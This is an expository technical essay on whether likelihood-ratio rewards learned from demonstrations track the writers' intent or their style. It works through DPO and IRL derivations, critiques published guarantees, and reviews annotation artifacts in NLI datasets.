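# Do likelihood-ratio rewards learned from demonstrations track intent or style?

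## What a likelihood-ratio reward is, and how intent can be told from style

A likelihood-ratio reward scores a piece of text by comparing its probability under two versions of a language model: the original, and one that developers have trained further on example answers. The score is high if the further training made the text more probable and low if it made the text less probable. Researchers use these scores to rank candidate answers and to train models, reasoning that training on good examples raises the probability of what makes them good. But it also raises the probability of the writers' habits, such as a favourite opening, a usual length or a fondness for bulleted lists. How much of the score reflects the writers' intent and how much reflects their style is an empirical question.

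### Base models and demonstrations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. For Meta's Llama 3, this text contained more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests.

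To get answers, developers collect demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts, written by a person or a stronger model to show the behaviour wanted. For example, Zeng and colleagues pair the prompt "Where is the capital of the US?" with the answer "Washington, DC". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the base model to give the demonstrations higher probability, token by token. Every token enters the training loss in the same way, whether or not the writer cared about it. A model that fitted the demonstrations perfectly would reproduce the demonstrators' whole distribution of answers, including how often those answers begin with "Certainly".

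Developers rely on demonstrations because the quality they want, such as helpfulness, is hard to write as a formula. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation as a series of decisions, one per token, in which everything is well specified except the reward. They compare it to ALVINN, an early self-driving system that learned by imitating human drivers because nobody could write an equation for good driving. A likelihood ratio is attractive because it would recover the missing reward from the demonstrations.

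### From a reward to a ratio

The formula comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the answers that earned more. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, so that the text stays fluent and varied. With x for the prompt, y for the answer, π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the aim is to

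maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities that two models give to text sampled from the first. It equals zero only when the models agree everywhere. The number β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the known solution:

π_new(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

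The best model, π_new, gives each answer a probability equal to its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update on evidence, with the reference model as the prior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof. Writing the reward in terms of π_new turns the objective into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_new). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals π_new.

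Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the formula on which everything else rests:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_new(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + c(x), where c(x) = β · log Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(1) and exp(0) gives weights of 0.54 and 0.80, which sum to 1.34, so the new probabilities are 0.405 and 0.595. To recover the rewards from the two sets of probabilities, we take the log ratios, which are ln(0.405/0.2) = 0.70 for A and ln(0.595/0.8) = −0.30 for B. These differ by 1, as the true rewards do, but each is 0.30 too low. This offset is the constant c(x), which equals ln 1.34.

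Nobody can compute that constant for real text, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, but not when we compare answers to different prompts. If a poem scores 5 and an answer to a tax question scores 2, that is no reason to think the poem is the better answer.

The derivation starts from a model trained by reinforcement learning, but the ratio exists for any two models. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that any fine-tuned model, however it was trained, is the exact optimum for the reward β · log(π_ft/π_ref), where π_ft is the fine-tuned model. The two models can also differ in size, as *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes when using the ratio to train a smaller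 model from a larger one. Because the formula is this general, it offers no evidence about intent, and even a model fine-tuned only on a verbal tic would be optimal for its own likelihood ratio.

Some researchers nevertheless interpret the ratio as reflecting intent. Mitchell and colleagues use the example of asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small base model spreads its probability over a year and some cities, while its fine-tuned version puts its probability on cities. They describe the ratio between the two as the behaviour of following the user's intent. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) make the assumption explicit in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their numerator comes from the same model as the denominator, but with a demonstration in the prompt, and they posit that the resulting shift "reflects the expert's true intent".

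They checked the assumption on a 7-billion-parameter model that had to pick the correct software call for a request. The model solved 42% of cases unaided and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt, and its reasoning was valid in the 50 traces they read by hand. That is good evidence that the shift contains the substance of the task, but it doesn't show what else the shift contains. The model fine-tuned on the demonstrations (SFT) had moved 1.26 nats (units of KL divergence) from the base model, compared with 0.68 for the model that only had a demonstration in its prompt, at the same accuracy on the new task. So a good part of what SFT changed was not needed to get the calls right, and some of that may be wording.

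### The score, token by token

Since an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, the log ratio is a sum over them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive this form for models trained on preferences, and Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use it with demonstrations alone, as part of an argument that SFT is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from behaviour. With β set to 1, a token earns

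log π_ft(token | text so far) − log π_ref(token | text so far)

If the fine-tuned model gives a token probability 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.2, the token's reward is therefore ln 3, or about 1.10. The reward is zero if both models give the token the same probability, and negative if training made it less likely.

This example uses the question about the US capital, with invented probabilities and each word or punctuation mark counted as one token. The probability of opening with "Certainly" is 0.2 under the base model and 0.6 under the fine-tuned model. The colon that follows has probability 0.5 under both. After the colon, fine-tuning raises the probability of "Washington" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers that of "Boston" from 0.02 to 0.01. It also lowers the probability of opening directly with "Washington" from 0.4 to 0.2, because the demonstrators seldom began that way.

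| Answer | Token rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly: Washington | 1.10 + 0 + 0.41 | 1.50 |
| Certainly: Boston | 1.10 + 0 − 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Washington | −0.69 | −0.69 |

When two answers have the same opening, the one with the right city gets a reward 1.10 higher than the one with the wrong city, so the reward does depend on correctness. But a wrong answer in the demonstrators' style also gets a reward 1.10 higher than a right answer without that style.

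The example also shows why style has an advantage. The ratio measures change, and fine-tuning may barely change the probabilities of facts the base model had already learned. A habit that the base model lacked can therefore earn more reward than one of those facts. If fine-tuning had raised the probability of "Washington" from 0.95 to 0.96, the correct city would have earned only 0.01. Mitchell and colleagues say that the knowledge from pre-training is in the base model's probabilities, and that the ratio holds what fine-tuning added.

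The choice of reference model determines which training changes the reward measures. The reference is usually the base model, but Li and colleagues use a copy saved halfway through SFT, so that their reward reflects only what the second half of training changed. Some subtraction is needed with any reference because the log probability of a token is never above zero, so a reward based on the fine-tuned model's log probabilities alone would favour short answers. Subtracting the reference model's log probabilities removes this automatic penalty on length, although a long answer can still accumulate many small positive terms.

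Very rare tokens also distort the score. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores ln 1000, about 6.9, even though neither model is likely to write it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) met this problem when they scored whole vocabularies in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. To suppress it, they multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models.

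### Demonstrations and preference pairs

Much research applies the same formula to preference data. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person preferred. Training widens the gap between the log ratio of the preferred answer and that of the rejected one. The constant c(x) cancels because both answers share a prompt. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO and SFT on demonstrations both learn a reward of this form.

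The data matter more than the formula for telling intent from style. If both answers in a preference pair begin with "Certainly", the opening adds about the same amount to each answer's reward and largely cancels out. A demonstration has no rejected answer to compare against, so SFT raises the probability of whatever the demonstrations share and the base model lacks, and the data don't show that a shared opening is irrelevant. Some methods add a comparison by training a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the model's own output.

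Preference pairs add biases, since people often prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. A result about a DPO model therefore shows what errors a likelihood ratio can make, but not how often a ratio learned from demonstrations makes them. The error could be larger or smaller with demonstrations.

### What counts as intent

Intent here means the properties of an answer that the demonstrators would still want if the wording were changed. A stylistic artifact is a regularity in the demonstrators' wording, format or length that they did not mean as a goal. Intent can include form as well as content, because people often want a particular form. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred reply drafts a courteous apology, and the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy. Courtesy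 is the point of such an email, so a reward that ignored it would miss the intent. Brevity in a summary and valid syntax in a data file are part of the intent in the same way.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell intent from style. It divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which only correlate with quality in the data. If the data were collected again with a different labeller or a different source of answers, the link between causal attributes and quality should hold, but the spurious correlations might change. For example, if a second tutor were given the professor's email, their version would still be courteous but might not include the phrase "I encountered unexpected challenges".

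The criterion is hard to apply when every demonstrator followed the same style guide, or when a single model wrote all the demonstrations, because there is no second source to compare. Experimenters can avoid this problem by adding an artifact that is clearly not part of the demonstrators' purpose. For example, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on answers after adding the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of them.

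### Three tests

These definitions lead to three tests, each of which catches failures that the others miss.

The rewording test changes an answer's phrasing but keeps its meaning. The score will change, since different tokens receive different rewards, but a reworded good answer should still score higher than a bad answer to the same prompt. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations to the inputs of reward models. Its paraphrasing instruction asks for exactly the same meaning but also the same style, so it is a milder test than a rewrite that removes the demonstrators' style. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses paraphrases further from the original wording, such as "My response would be certainly" for answers that should score high and "I lean toward nope" for answers that should score low.

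The substance test changes what an answer says and keeps its style fixed. It is needed because a reward that gave every answer the same score would never reverse a ranking under rewording, even though it could not tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used one model to write both the correct and the incorrect answers, so that authorship could not reveal which was wrong. It includes a concise, a detailed and a formatted version of each answer, and its hardest comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. *RightDiff* (2026) reports results on this benchmark.

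One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct explanation naming quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a vague closing clause to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, a change nineteen times as large as the one caused by the physics error. The example uses a single prompt and an explicit reward model, which scores answers directly through an added output layer, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show that likelihood ratios share it.

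The optimisation test asks whether answers improve when something maximises the score. The simplest procedure is best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A flaw too rare to matter among ten answers can decide the winner among a thousand, and Srivastava and colleagues use large N for that reason. Reinforcement learning presses harder still. If the reward and the KL penalty have equal weight, the optimum is the fine-tuned model itself and nothing is gained. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply the reward by a factor λ, which gives

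log π = log π_ft + (λ − 1) · (log π_ft − log π_ref), up to a constant

When λ is above 1, the new model moves further than the fine-tuned model in whatever direction fine-tuning moved the base model. In the example of the US capital, the base model opened with "Certainly" 20% of the time and the fine-tuned model 60%. Applying the formula to the first token with λ = 2, and treating all openings other than "Certainly" and "Washington" as one group, raises the rate to 90%. The formula would amplify a gain in accuracy in the same way. The measure of improvement must therefore not reward the demonstrators' style. Checking answers to mathematics problems meets this requirement, but a judge model that scores courteous openings higher would count the rise to 90% as an improvement.

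## What the mathematics allows the reward to recover

*Beyond Imitation* (Li et al.) formalizes the argument that a likelihood ratio captures what demonstrators want. It proves that SFT is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and adds two guarantees about the result. The equivalence is correct, but the guarantees have flaws. Even if the flaws were fixed, the guarantees would apply to a reward that contains the demonstrators' habits as well as their aims.

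### How fine-tuning becomes reward inference

In IRL, a candidate reward r explains the demonstrations well if they score nearly as high on it as the best that any model could do. The comparison gives each model extra credit for entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Researchers usually also subtract a regulariser ψ(r), a penalty that stops the reward from growing without limit. The objective is

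(average reward of the demonstrations) − (average reward of the model + its entropy) − ψ(r)

The search wants the model that makes this quantity smallest and the reward that makes it largest. Searching for both at once tends to be unstable, so Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced the two searches with a search for one function, Q. For text, Q(s, a) is the total reward still to come, entropy included, when a model writes token a in context s and continues as well as possible. The context is the prompt plus everything written so far. Each context then has a value,

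V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all possible next tokens a

and the best model writes token a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

A language model already computes its probabilities this way from its logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens, so the logits can serve as Q. Rafailov and colleagues conclude in *From r to Q* that every language model is optimal for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

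The reward for a single token is what remains after subtracting the value of the next context, Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}). Li and colleagues set the regulariser to zero. For a demonstration of H tokens, the objective is then

J = Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_0)

where V(s_0) is the best that any model could do from the prompt. The main step of the proof adds and subtracts V(s_t) in each term:

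Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) = [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] + [V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})]

The first bracket is the log probability of the token. The second brackets form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only V(s_0) − V(s_H) is left. No reward follows the last token, so V(s_H) is zero, and V(s_0) cancels against the last term of J. What remains is

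J = Σ log π(a_t|s_t)

which is exactly what SFT maximises.

A two-token answer illustrates the cancellation. Suppose its successive contexts have values 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and its tokens have Q equal to 1.6 and 1.2. The token rewards are 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. Their sum, 1.3, minus the initial value of 2.0 is −0.7. The log probabilities are 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4 and 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which also sum to −0.7.

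This proof uses no reference model. The reward it finds corresponds to log π_ft alone, and Li and colleagues subtract the log probability under a reference afterwards to remove the penalty on length. Wang and colleagues include the reference from the start by replacing the entropy term with a KL penalty. The token reward is then a log ratio, and log π_ref drops out of the training loss because it doesn't depend on the model being trained. Their derivation also has a gap, because it relies on total variation, a measure of distance between distributions. Garg and colleagues show that this choice confines every reward to the range from −½ to ½, which excludes the 1.10 that "Certainly" received in the example of the US capital.

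Zeng and colleagues define inverse reinforcement learning as the search for the model that makes the demonstrations most probable, among models that are optimal for some reward under a KL penalty. Every fine-tuned model is optimal for the log ratio of its own probabilities to the reference model's. If any reward is allowed, the optimality condition therefore excludes no models, and the search is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

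IRL therefore differs from SFT only when something limits the reward. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers that are equally likely under the reference model. The demonstrations contain only the third. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If no reward may exceed a cap R, IRL gives that answer a probability of e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)), which is 79% when R/β is 2. The cap keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, but it limits rewards for both aims and habits. To favour aims, the limit would have to rule out rewards for style.

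### What the demonstrations determine

The demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping. This shaping adds Φ(next context) − Φ(current context) to every token's reward, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each context. Over a whole answer, the additions sum to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero at the end of every answer, the total rewards of all answers to a prompt change by the same amount, so neither the answers' ranking nor the best model changes.

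Shaping can move reward freely from one token to another. In the earlier example, the tokens of "Certainly: Washington" received rewards of 1.10, 0 and 0.41. A suitable Φ would change these to 0, 0 and 1.50, and the new rewards would fit the demonstrations equally well. Behaviour therefore cannot determine which token deserves the credit, and the token-level log ratio is one of many conventions for assigning it.

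The reward for whole answers has much less freedom. If the fine-tuned model matches the demonstrators' distribution perfectly, the formula that Zeng and colleagues give fixes the reward differences between answers. For example, if the demonstrators wrote one answer three times as often as the reference model does, and another exactly as often, the first gets β · ln 3 more reward, regardless of why they wrote it more often. Style is therefore part of the reward that the data determine exactly, and more data would not remove it.

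### The bound on reward error

Li and colleagues' first guarantee concerns a reward inferred from an imperfect model. It states that if the model is nearly right, so is the reward:

‖r̂(π) − r*‖ ≤ (1/μ) · ‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖

Here ρ_π is how often model π reaches each context and writes each token there, and ρ_E is the same for the demonstrators. The reward r̂(π) best separates the demonstrations from the model's text, and r* is the reward at the solution of the whole problem. The number μ measures how strongly convex the regulariser is, meaning how sharply it curves upwards in every direction. A simple example is (μ/2) · ‖r‖², which penalises the squares of the rewards.

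However, the equivalence with SFT requires a regulariser of zero. Garg and colleagues define the penalty on a reward x as x − φ(x), and the "linear conjugate" in the proof means φ(x) = x, so the penalty is zero everywhere. It therefore has no curvature, which makes μ zero and the right-hand side of the bound infinite.

The inferred reward r̂(π) then also no longer exists. If the model writes some token less often than the demonstrators do, raising that token's reward improves the objective without limit. Zeng and colleagues point out the same unbounded growth for a linear loss and recommend a logistic loss instead.

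*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases with one formula, the SFT loss plus a squared penalty with weight λ. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to the SFT loss and lacks the curvature that the bound needs. A positive λ gives a regularised method whose solutions differ from those of SFT.

There is also an error in the proof. At the best reward for a given model, the gradient of ψ equals ρ_E − ρ_π. Li and colleagues assume that the model matches the demonstrators exactly at the solution, and conclude that the gradient of ψ is zero at r*. But ψ is strongly convex, so its gradient is zero only at its minimum, which depends on ψ alone. For the squared penalty, that minimum is a reward of zero for every token. Such an r* carries no information about the demonstrations, including whether the demonstrators told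 the truth or lied.

The assumption behind this step is false in general. If every reward were zero, the best model would choose tokens at random, which is not how the demonstrators write. Garg and colleagues say in their appendix that the regularised solution stays close to the expert but "may not be exactly equal". Keeping the gradient at its true value fixes the proof. The bound then applies to the model's distance from the regularised solution, and r* does depend on the demonstrations.

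The repaired version involves a trade-off, which a small calculation shows. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the demonstrators choose A 80% of the time and B 20%. Without a regulariser, the difference in reward is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With the penalty (μ/2) · ‖r‖², the solution is as follows:

| μ | Reward of A minus reward of B | Model's probability of A | Multiplier in the bound, 1/μ |
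|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 75% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.34 | 79% | 100 |
| 0 (SFT) | 1.39 | 80% | no bound |

A strong regulariser gives a tight bound, but around a reward that understates what the demonstrators did. As the regularisation strength μ falls, the reward approaches the SFT reward and the bound loosens until it disappears.

### The bound on improvement

The second guarantee is about training on the inferred reward. If training raises the average score on r̂ by m, the average score on the true reward r rises by at least

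m − 2H · ε

where H is the maximum length in tokens and ε is the largest difference between r and r̂ for any token in any context. At each position, the old and the new model's probabilities can differ by at most 2 when one adds up the absolute differences, and each unit of difference can hide an error of ε. There are H positions, hence 2H · ε.

With answers of up to 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound subtracts 10 units from the apparent gain, so it guarantees a real gain only when the apparent gain exceeds 10. An error of 0.01 is small, about the effect of mistaking a probability of 0.600 for 0.606, but 10 units over 500 tokens is only 0.02 per token, which training might well reach. The bound could therefore be useful if someone could show that the largest error is this small, which the bound on reward error does not do.

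By the proof's definitions, the error is much larger. The true reward there equals log π_ft up to shaping, while r̂ is log π_ft − log π_ref. They differ by the token's log probability under the reference model, which is 4.6 in magnitude for a token with probability 0.01. Shaping cannot account for this difference, because its sum over an answer's tokens varies from one answer to another.

Defining the true reward relative to the same reference, as Wang and colleagues do, removes the discrepancy. But then r and r̂ are the same reward up to shaping, and the guarantee is only that raising the log ratio raises the log ratio. Li and colleagues' trained models did beat the SFT models when GPT-4o compared them, but this bound does not explain that result.

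A reader who cares about intent would want r to be the reward for what the demonstrators meant. In that case, a simpler bound applies. If the errors in whole-answer scores span S units, the true gain is at least m − S. When those errors are rewards for style, S is the total reward available from style, and the first S units of gain in training could come from style alone.

### Substance and style in a single score

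The chain rule of probability shows how much that could be. Let z stand for the substance of an answer, such as the claims it makes, including any courtesy or format that the demonstrators intended. The probability of an answer y is the probability of its substance times the probability of that wording given the substance. The log ratio therefore splits exactly into two parts:

log π_ft(y)/π_ref(y) = log π_ft(z)/π_ref(z) + log π_ft(y|z)/π_ref(y|z)

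The left-hand part rewards substance and the right-hand part rewards style. The identity holds wherever one draws the line between substance and style. Neither the identity nor the SFT loss makes the reward for style small.

If the fine-tuned model matches the demonstrators, the intent and style parts of the log ratio each average to a KL divergence over the demonstrators' answers, which is never negative. The demonstrators' style therefore earns a positive reward on average whenever it differs from the base model's. Whether the log ratio tracks intent depends on how large the intent part is relative to the style part.

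Suppose that honest substance earns +1 and harmful substance −1, that the demonstrators' manner earns +3, and that a plain manner earns 0.

| Answer | Substance | Style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, in the demonstrators' manner | +1 | +3 | 4 |
| Harmful, in the demonstrators' manner | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| Honest, plain | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, plain | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A harmful answer in the demonstrators' manner scores 2, while an honest answer in a plain manner scores 1. Ordinary probabilities can produce these scores. Fine-tuning could raise the share of honest answers from 30% to 82% and lower the share of harmful ones from 30% to 11%, with evasive answers making up the rest. It could also raise the share of answers in the demonstrators' manner from 4% to 80% and leave the plain manner at 10%, while other styles become rarer. The model would then be much more honest by any usual standard,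 but the reward for style would still be larger than the reward for honesty, because the base model rarely wrote in the demonstrators' manner.

The reward in this example responds to honesty. It ranks the honest answer above the harmful one when both are in the demonstrators' manner and when both are plain, so it passes the substance test. But it ranks a plain honest answer below a harmful one in the demonstrators' manner. In general, honest answers always score higher than harmful ones only if the reward for style varies by less than the reward gap for substance, which is 2 here.

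How much this matters depends on where the answers come from. A fine-tuned model that writes in the demonstrators' manner 80% of the time will mostly produce candidates that the reward can rank. Answers from another model, or from a person with a different style, are harder to rank. The highest score still goes to the honest answer in the right manner, so training would end up there if the model can produce such an answer. On a question it cannot answer correctly, the model can gain more reward only through style.

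Removing the style reward by calculation is impractical because the probability of a given substance is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it, and nobody can list them. The style terms nearly cancel, however, if the reference model already writes in the demonstrators' style. The half-trained checkpoint that Li and colleagues use would have this effect if models learned most of the style in the first half of training, but the proof does not establish whether they do.

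The calculations so far also assume that the model fits the demonstrators' distribution everywhere. A real model is trained on a limited number of answers, and each training step also changes the probabilities of other answers that share tokens with them. The reward for unseen answers could therefore depend on style more or less than it does in the example.

### Habits and preferences

Inferring rewards from frequencies requires an assumption about the demonstrators. According to Wang and colleagues, IRL assumes that the expert is optimal for some reward. SFT makes a similar assumption by weighting every token equally, which *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes as treating each one as a "gold standard". The version of IRL that Zeng and colleagues describe always treats the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

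When the assumption holds, IRL can work very well. Garg and colleagues tested their method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But a known reward defined that task, and the expert was good at it. When people write demonstrations, their reflexes, templates and favourite phrases also affect the text.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone cannot identify a reward. A KL penalty removes this particular ambiguity, because a demonstrator with zero reward would write like the reference model, and every departure from that model is attributed to the reward. In the example of the US capital, the theory implies that the demonstrators value the word "Certainly" at ln 3. It cannot represent a writer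 who uses the word out of habit without valuing it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) generalized the problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The same behaviour can come from a rational planner with one reward, a planner with the opposite reward that always chooses the worst action, or a planner with no reward that follows fixed habits. They prove that choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the true preferences, because degenerate explanations such as these are about as simple as the simplest one available. In their view, identifying those preferences requires assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which more observations of behaviour cannot supply.

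Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the simplest way to generate human behaviour might involve people's actual preferences and faults, in which case simplicity would favour the right explanation. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a model of the demonstrator's planner on simulated navigation tasks, but they needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Both replies seem fair, but neither solves the problem for the likelihood ratio, which fixes the planner in advance and does not model habits.

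For text, it helps to also assume that different writers share aims but differ in habits. Averaging over writers then weakens the style reward, up to a limit. Suppose each of ten demonstrators has a distinct style, which that demonstrator uses 80% of the time and the base model uses 4% of the time. A model trained on all ten uses each style about 8% of the time, so the reward for that style falls from ln(0.80/0.04) = 3.0 to ln(0.08/0.04) = 0.7. In the example above, the reward for the harmful answer in one of these styles would drop to −0.3, below the honest plain answer's reward of 1.

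Pooling ten equally frequent writers lowers the log ratio by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, however long the answer is. This is because a model that fits all ten gives an answer at least a tenth of the probability that a model of the answer's author alone would give it. A short phrase that would add 3 units of reward can therefore lose most of it, while a manner that runs through a long answer and would add 30 units in total still adds at least 27.7. The reduction could grow with length only if each writer's habits also varied within an answer.

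### Values the base model already has

The log ratio can also give no reward for a value that the demonstrators care about deeply, if the base model's answers already reflect it as often as theirs do. Similarly, a fact that the base model had already learned gets almost no reward. Suppose 95% of the base model's answers to some type of question are honest, and 95% of the demonstrators' answers are too. Then honesty gets a reward of ln(0.95/0.95) = 0, and dishonesty also gets 0, so the reward ranks the answers by style instead.

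The reward can even have the wrong sign. If the base model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and the demonstrators, through carelessness, give it 2% of the time, that answer gets a reward of ln 2, or about +0.7. The reward is positive because the demonstrators gave the answer more often than the base model did, even though they avoided it 98% of the time.

This does less damage when the reward is used with its reference model. The KL penalty in the objective discourages the trained model from moving away from the reference model's probabilities, which reflect the shared values. This protection weakens as developers increase the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. It disappears when they use the ratio alone to rank answers from other sources, or to train a different model that never had those values.

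## Annotation artifacts: how collected text gives away its writers' habits

How much a likelihood-ratio reward tracks style depends on how strongly writers' habits show in real text. The best-studied example predates these rewards: in 2018, two groups of researchers showed that a simple classifier could solve much of a standard test of language understanding while seeing only half of each problem. The workers who wrote that half had unintentionally left clues to the answers.

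### Solving a two-sentence problem from one sentence

In the natural language inference (NLI) test, a system reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). To build the SNLI dataset, Bowman and colleagues showed crowd workers the captions of photographs and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. One caption described a woman on a loading dock selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. The hypotheses were that there were "at least three people" on the dock (entailment), that the woman was selling sticks to provide for her family (neutral), and that she was not taking money for the sticks (contradiction).

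Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used only words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it never saw a premise. Since the label describes how two sentences relate, such a classifier should do little better than always guessing the most common label. It did much better:

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
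|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |

MultiNLI is a later dataset whose premises come from more varied sources, including fiction, letters and telephone calls.

Gururangan and colleagues called the clues "annotation artifacts" and suggested they came from the workers' tricks for writing quickly. To write something true, workers generalised, so that a dog became an "animal" and a beach became "outdoors". To write something that might be true, they added a detail or a reason, with words such as "tall" or "because". To write something false, they used "nobody", or described someone as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. Length was also a clue, as the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer, perhaps because workers made them by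 deleting words from the caption.

Some of the annotators' habits may have come from their instructions. The example in the SNLI guidelines turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became markers of entailment. A company that gives its demonstrators a model answer also risks having them copy its wording.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. In the SNLI hypotheses they counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. In another dataset, whose builders had replaced words automatically, the clue to the label was grammar. Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled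 as not entailed. They found 88% of the first group grammatical, compared with 20% of the second.

On one dataset, the classifier scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for always guessing the most common label, partly by using knowledge about the world rather than writers' habits, such as that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. It could still apply this knowledge without using the premise. The same complication arises with rewards, because some properties of a good response do not depend on the prompt.

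### Learning the writer instead of the task

An annotation artifact lets a model learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails where the accidental clue no longer predicts the intended property. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes partial-input tests as a way to expose shortcut learning and cites Geirhos and colleagues (2020) for the general idea.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full NLI models used the shortcut by dividing the test problems into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right (Easy) and those it got wrong (Hard). The best of three models scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, though some Hard problems may be difficult for other reasons. The 72.7% score is evidence that the model used the premise too, since a model that copied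 the classifier's answers would have scored zero on the Hard part.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) asked whether models also learn the habits of individual writers. One of their datasets, OpenBookQA, contains 5,457 science questions by 84 workers, one of whom wrote 24% of them. A model could recognise this worker's questions with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. A question-answering model was 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate on questions by workers whose writing was absent from its training data than on a random selection of questions.

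To check whether those workers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific writers and moved 10 to 30% of a writer's questions into the training data, keeping its total size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, both in OpenBookQA and in a second dataset, CommonsenseQA. Familiarity with the writer therefore explained much of the difference.

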